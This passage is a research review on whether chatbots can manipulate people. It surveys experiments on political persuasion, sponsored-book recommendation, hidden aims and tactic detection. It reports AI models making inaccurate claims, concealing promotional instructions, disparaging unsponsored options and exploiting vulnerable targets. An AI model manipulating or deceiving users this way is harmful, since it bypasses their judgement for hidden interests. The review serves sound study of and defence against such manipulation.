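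GPT-5's result is hard to explain if language models can only associate cues with behaviour. To give Olivia a false belief, a player has to work out what she will see and when, and arrange events accordingly. Slater and colleagues caution that a model might do this by a shortcut, and a recipe like "show her the object, send her out, move the object" would solve many of the simpler tasks. But the recipe would need a lot of adjustment for a task with three goals and beliefs about beliefs, and GPT-5 still succeeded at that more than 60% of the time.

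Unlike the task that o3 failed, however, this test never required GPT-5 to find out what anybody believed, because the characters' beliefs followed from what it had let them see. In this respect the test is closer to the revealed condition of MindGames, in which o3 also beat people. The characters have no desires that matter either, and they always go where the player sends them. In the appliance shop, this is like having a colleague hide all but two of the dehumidifiers before a customer comes in, so that the customer believes only two are left. That takes planning, but it doesn't require knowing whether the customer cares about noise.

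GPT-5 is also newer than o3, so the different results may partly reflect progress. No MindGames results seem to have been published for models newer than o3, and models have improved a great deal since April 2025. If GPT-5 or a newer model played the hidden condition, its first message would be the most informative thing to record, because a persuader that has noticed how little it knows would start by asking a question.

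## What the gap means for manipulation by conversational AI

Language models can persuade people without finding out what those people think, as o3 did in MindGames, so the models may still be able to manipulate people despite planning poorly. How much this weakness matters depends on where persuasion becomes manipulation and on what makes chatbots persuasive.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

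Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. Manipulation bypasses or exploits the target's judgement, while rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the target free to think them over. A salesperson who explains how quickly a dehumidifier would dry the basement is using rational persuasion, but it becomes manipulation if they notice that the customer has a baby and invent a story about deadly mould. The invented story is also deception, which Jones and Bergen define as manipulation that works by producing false beliefs.

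A persuader who says only true things but selects them carefully is harder to classify. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a bedroom dehumidifier. The chatbot accurately describes one model's capacity and warranty but doesn't mention that the machine hums all night. Jones and Bergen give selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

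Leaving out facts can't be enough for manipulation, because all advocates do it. Nobody expects a defence lawyer to make the prosecution's case, and the jury knows whose side the lawyer is on. But the customer may take the chatbot for a neutral adviser. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) makes a hidden aim central to manipulation, one that the target hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. By that standard, not mentioning the hum is manipulative if the customer believes the chatbot is trying to find the best machine for the bedroom.

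Definitions also differ on intent. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberate, which is hard to apply if nobody told the chatbot to hide the hum and it learned to do so from thousands of sales pages that don't mention noise. Jones and Bergen avoid the problem by counting any output that induces false beliefs as deception, and calling it strategic only if it depends on rewards or instructions. Researchers can test for this without deciding whether a model has intentions. If the chatbot mentions the hum when instructed to inform customers but omits it when instructed to sell, the omission is strategic. The hum disturbs the customer's sleep just as much whether or not the omission is strategic, but the shop would need a different remedy in each case.

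### Persuading without reading the target

The largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots give little support to the hope that a system that misreads people will be bad at manipulating them, even though exploiting a weakness seems to require knowing where it is. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

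A typical conversation moved people by 7 to 11 points. The table shows how much various changes added.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, in open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, in commercial models | 0.63 |
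| Telling the model to provide information, instead of just to persuade | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the target | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict how much a reply would change the target's belief. At each turn, it chose the best of at least twelve candidate replies.

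Information about the target added the least. Some models received the person's initial rating and written reasons for it, and others also received nine facts such as age and political party. One of the eight instructions tested told the model to use deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks about the target's experiences and listens without judging. It did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

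Across the eight instructions, those that produced more checkable factual claims were also more persuasive, with each extra claim associated with an increase of about 0.30 points. The instructions also differed in other ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that the claims caused the difference in persuasion. But the reward model also increased the number of claims most where it increased persuasion most.

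The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation. The inaccuracy may be a by-product of making models more persuasive rather than a cause of their persuasiveness, because telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but not more persuasive.

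The failure of deep canvassing could mean that listening doesn't persuade people, or that models are bad at listening, in which case their poor understanding does hold them back. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) helps distinguish these explanations because it included human persuaders. It compared newer models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 further than canvassers and 4.6 further than debaters. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts.

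The models' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When a model was limited to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit affected more than the number of facts, because people also felt less well understood. But their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood.

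Giving people a lot of information comes close to manipulation when many of the claims are wrong and the target has no time to check them. In the 2026 study, whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). A model can apparently get past people's judgement by giving them more claims than they can assess, which requires no insight into the individual.

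Among people the researchers contacted again, after a median of ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Sounding convincing and arguing well

Earlier comparisons between models and people found smaller differences. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, using

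g = c × (average effect of AI − average effect of people) / standard deviation

where c is a small correction for sample size. The overall g was 0.02, which is practically no difference. The result varied a great deal between studies, however, and about three-quarters of that variation was more than chance would produce.

The meta-analysis doesn't necessarily contradict the 2026 results. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation, so the models in those seven couldn't add claims over several turns. The type of model, the format and the subject together reportedly explain 82% of the variation between studies, but with only twelve comparisons, almost any few factors would seem to explain a lot.

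In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) separated how convincing a debater sounds from how well they argue. They built PERSUASIO, a platform on which 13 computer science students and nine AI systems debated government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Its rules come from a formal theory of argument. A speaker can make a claim, ask why, give reasons, question, concede or retract. They lose if they concede the opponent's opening claim or withdraw their own. If neither happens in time, the debate is a draw.

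The researchers also showed pairs of excerpts to 3,234 people and asked which speaker was more persuasive. They turned both kinds of result into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater i a strength θᵢ so that

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

All nine AI systems ranked above all 13 students for how persuasive they sounded. Under the formal rules, a student came first, and students took five of the top ten places in the printed ranking (six according to the text).

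Robinson and colleagues conclude that fluent models argue less well than they sound. The gap is real, but the models still placed higher than the students in the formal ranking, at 8th on average compared with about 14th. Their lead was smaller than it had been for sounding persuasive, and the two systems that had come top for that, both of which looked up supporting material, fell to 13th and 14th.

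The formal ranking is also a doubtful measure of logic. The debates had no independent judge, and a model lost when it said something it classed as a concession. A model trained to be agreeable may therefore lose debates that a stubborn student would draw. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, all from 2025 or earlier. Still, the result fits the political experiments, in which the number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. A listener who mistakes fluency for good reasoning is vulnerable to a fluent persuader, even one that doesn't understand the listener.

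### A chatbot with books to sell

Those experiments measured opinions. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether chatbots could steer what people choose. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books in the US to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and secretly designated one in five as "sponsored". They chose the sponsored books at random, so if a chatbot recommended those books more often, a better fit with the reader couldn't be the reason.

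Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows, on average, what share of the books participants named were actually sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

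| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

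The conversational format made little difference by itself, but instructing the models to persuade did, and the instruction worked about equally well with all five. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot noticed any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting.

The chatbot's influence was 5.7 points lower with sponsored labels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The margin of error is roughly seven points, so the labels might have done nothing or might have cut the influence by twelve points. The two results also come from separate experiments run a few weeks apart. It is safer to conclude that the labels left most of the effect in place than that they don't work.

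Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar instead of their book. People who had talked to a promotional chatbot kept their book about as often as other participants, which the researchers take as evidence of real conviction. The evidence is weak because most people in every group took the dollar. After learning about the sponsorship, about five percentage points fewer of the people who had talked to a promotional chatbot kept their book.

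The chatbots' methods resemble the silence about the humming dehumidifier. They praised sponsored books, but praise was so common that the data can't show how much it helped. The two tactics most closely associated with success were attaching caveats to the other books and describing them without enthusiasm. The models chose these tactics during the conversation, so the association may partly reflect which customers were easier to steer. If the association is causal, a chatbot can influence a purchase without saying anything false about the product it is promoting.

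### Tailored pressure

A model that understood people better might be more dangerous because it could tailor its pressure to each person. It could offer friendship to a lonely customer and set a deadline for an anxious one. How much more persuasive this would make the model depends on how well it can already persuade with a message that works on most people, and studies of personalisation have produced conflicting results on this.

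*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites four experiments with 1,788 participants, in which messages that ChatGPT had adapted to the reader were more influential than generic ones. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), the difference appeared both in people's willingness to pay or donate and in how persuasive they found the messages. *Successive Training Stages* also describes a debate experiment with 900 people, in which GPT-4 had a 64.4% success rate when it had information about its opponent, and 81.2% higher odds of persuading than a human without that information. These figures appear to be the same result in two forms, since 0.644 / 0.356 is 1.81. Because the comparison changes both the persuader and its information, it can't show what the information contributed.

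*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared three kinds of donation appeal: generic, personalised, and personalised for the wrong kind of person. The personalised appeals raised more than the generic ones in one study but not in the other, while the wrongly personalised appeals consistently did worse. A persuader that misreads its target may therefore do better with a generic appeal, and this is one way poor understanding does limit manipulation.

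What researchers measure also matters. In the charitable-giving experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they donated. People may like a tailored message more without being any more persuaded.

The best estimate of the average benefit is 0.43 points, from the 2025 political experiments, which were far larger than the others. Hackenburg and colleagues think this result supports theories that people respond to messages in similar ways. If they do, a model would gain little by understanding each person better. But the average could be the same whether everybody moved by about half a point or one person in fifty moved by more than 20 points and the rest didn't move at all. The second possibility would be much more worrying, especially if the people who moved were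 lonely or in debt.

The small average may also mean that the models made poor use of the information they had. Many had the target's own explanation of their opinion, which should have been valuable. A model that could draw out the belief behind the opinion and build its case around that belief might gain much more.

The first sign of this might be shorter messages. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that one reason making many claims persuades people is that a long list is more likely to include the argument that appeals to a given person. If that is right, a model that asked a few good questions could find that argument and leave out the other thirty-odd claims. It could then persuade people by text message or over the phone, where making many claims is less of an advantage, and its influence would be harder to notice. Jones and Bergen point out that a chatbot can also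 remember the answers and hold back an argument until it knows enough to present it well.

An experiment could test this by limiting models to the length and speed of human messages and having every model ask its target questions first. Half the models would then receive the target's real answers, and the other half a stranger's. If the real answers made little difference, better understanding would add little to the risk. The researchers should also look at how the effects are distributed, since the danger may be concentrated in a small group of people.

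Some evidence suggests that models will exploit a target's weakness if they are told about it. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had four models try to persuade simulated targets who were, for example, anxious, gullible or averse to conflict. When the persuader was given these profiles, it used more unethical tactics and tailored them to the target's weakness, even when its goal was ethically neutral. But GPT-4o played the targets, so the experiment shows which tactics the persuaders would try on vulnerable people but not how well those tactics would work.

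### Understanding as protection

A model could also use its understanding of persuasion to help the person being persuaded. Suppose a customer shows a chatbot a seller's message that says "only two left" and asks what to make of it. A chatbot that recognizes the seller's aim as well as the tactic might explain that the seller wants to stop the customer from going home to compare prices, and suggest that the customer do so anyway. A model that misreads the aim can't give this warning, and will probably also miss the same kind of manipulation in its own replies.

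Tests suggest that models can detect some manipulation. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) reports scores between 65.2% and 89.7% for models including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 70B. They were consistently weak at spotting text that undermines the user's autonomy, the problem most central to manipulation. These models are old, so current ones may do better. Accuracy in naming tactics also varies greatly with the text and the labels.

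Even a perfect detector of tactics might not identify the conversations that change people's minds. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as loneliness, investing or privacy. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, or beneficial. The researchers measured users' beliefs before and after the conversations, then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. The results didn't track how far users' beliefs had moved.

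When Shen and colleagues asked models to predict the change directly, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the real changes. Such predictions can account for only about 9% to 25% of the variation (the square of the correlation). Some models also consistently predicted too much change, and others too little. A warning system based on these predictions would miss many of the people it was meant to protect and alarm many others needlessly.

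Akbulut and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a larger study of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, US and India. The model tried to influence their views on public policy, an investment or a food supplement. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics. For another, they gave it a hidden goal but no such instructions, and told it not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

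The researchers used a language model to look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, in the policy conversations. The cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they didn't, but the persuading model was about equally successful in both cases. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those that disparaged other groups were more likely to.

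These correlations don't show that guilt backfires, because the model may have resorted to it with people who were already resisting, as persuaders may do when they ask for donations. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested. But the comparison between the two versions was randomised, so it is better evidence that counting manipulative cues is a poor way to predict success.

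For the same reason, a model that checks its own replies needs to look for more than threats and flattery. The bookselling chatbots' flat descriptions would pass a check for those alone, since a flat description isn't wrong on its own. Detecting the bias requires comparing how the model described the sponsored books with how it described the rest, and working out what the difference would lead the customer to do, which takes some grasp of aims and effects.

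Even then, understanding protects the customer only if the model is working for the customer. A shop's chatbot might understand exactly how its caveats influenced customers and still have instructions to keep quiet. When the bookselling models had such instructions, fewer people noticed the promotion. A separate assistant chosen by the customer would be in a better position to speak up. Researchers could add one to the bookselling experiment and have it point out, for example, that the seller has found faults only with the books it isn't promoting. If more people then chose freely, that would be good evidence that understanding protects customers. General warnings and labels had little effect in that experiment, but people learned from them only which books were sponsored, not how the chatbot was steering them.

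### Will models use unethical tactics?

Models' willingness to manipulate depends on more than their ability. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested how often models would try to persuade a user of something plainly harmful. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 30% of cases, and GPT-4o did in most. The models were much more likely to refuse when the user asked for direct help with the same harmful act. Their developers seem to have trained them more thoroughly to recognise dangerous requests than to recognise dangerous arguments.

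Liu and colleagues measured refusals and tactics separately on 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams. Of the eight models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. Liu and colleagues see this as a gap in its safety training. Selection may partly explain it, because they scored each model only on the tasks it hadn't refused. A model that refuses the obvious scams is left with tasks whose harm is less obvious, and these may call for different tactics. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that every model accepted.

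More capable models aren't always more manipulative. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios in which a simulated user wanted advice, and scored the conversations for 15 manipulative tactics. Four of the five models with the highest general ability, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, had the highest manipulation scores. The exception, GPT-5.4, ranked second for ability but scored clearly lower for manipulation, which suggests that training can make a model more capable without making it more manipulative.

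GPT-4o played both the user and the judge in that study. The judge also read the models' private reasoning, so a model that wrote openly about strategy could score higher than one that behaved the same way but wrote less about it. Yue and colleagues report that more manipulative conversations left the user less able to resist (a correlation of −0.89). But the user was simulated, and the correlation is between averages for groups of conversations, which usually correlate much more strongly than individual conversations do. The results for real people in the studies by Shen and by Akbulut were less consistent.

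### What regulators and laboratories should measure

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, so a company can't escape the ban just by showing that it didn't intend the distortion. But as Akbulut and colleagues note, the ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is likely to. They also read the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

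This leaves out a lot of influence. A chatbot that talks someone into the wrong seven-dollar novel hasn't done them significant harm, even if it does the same to millions of others. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. They also argue that the process of manipulation wrongs people whether or not it succeeds, because it is an attempt to bypass their ability to decide for themselves. Developers can look for manipulative behaviour before they release a model, but harm to users usually becomes visible only afterwards.

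Google DeepMind, where Akbulut and colleagues work, measures both. Some of the study's results appeared in the documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, including the report on the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Akbulut and colleagues list Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers that discuss manipulation or related ideas in their public documents, though discussing a risk is a much weaker commitment than testing for it with people.

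If a laboratory can run only one kind of test, it should measure effects on people. A model that scores poorly at reading a persuader's intention can still move opinions by making many claims, and counting its manipulative phrases doesn't measure its influence. The test has to match the intended use, because results don't carry over well between topics or countries. Gemini was most effective in the investment task and least effective in the health task, where the information cards were unusually persuasive. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and US on most measures.

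Besides the average change of opinion right after a conversation, laboratories should report how many of the model's claims were false, whether people noticed that it was steering them, how much of the effect remained months later, and whether a few people moved much further than the rest. A model that shifts everyone slightly with accurate information is very different from one that has no effect on most people but persuades a few to empty their savings, even if the average change is the same.

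Tests of understanding are still worth running, because experiments with people on one model don't show what its successor might do. The most useful warning sign would be a model that starts asking its targets about their beliefs and fears without being told to, and then persuades them with fewer claims. A good doctor also asks questions before giving advice, so evaluators would have to look at what the model does with the answers.
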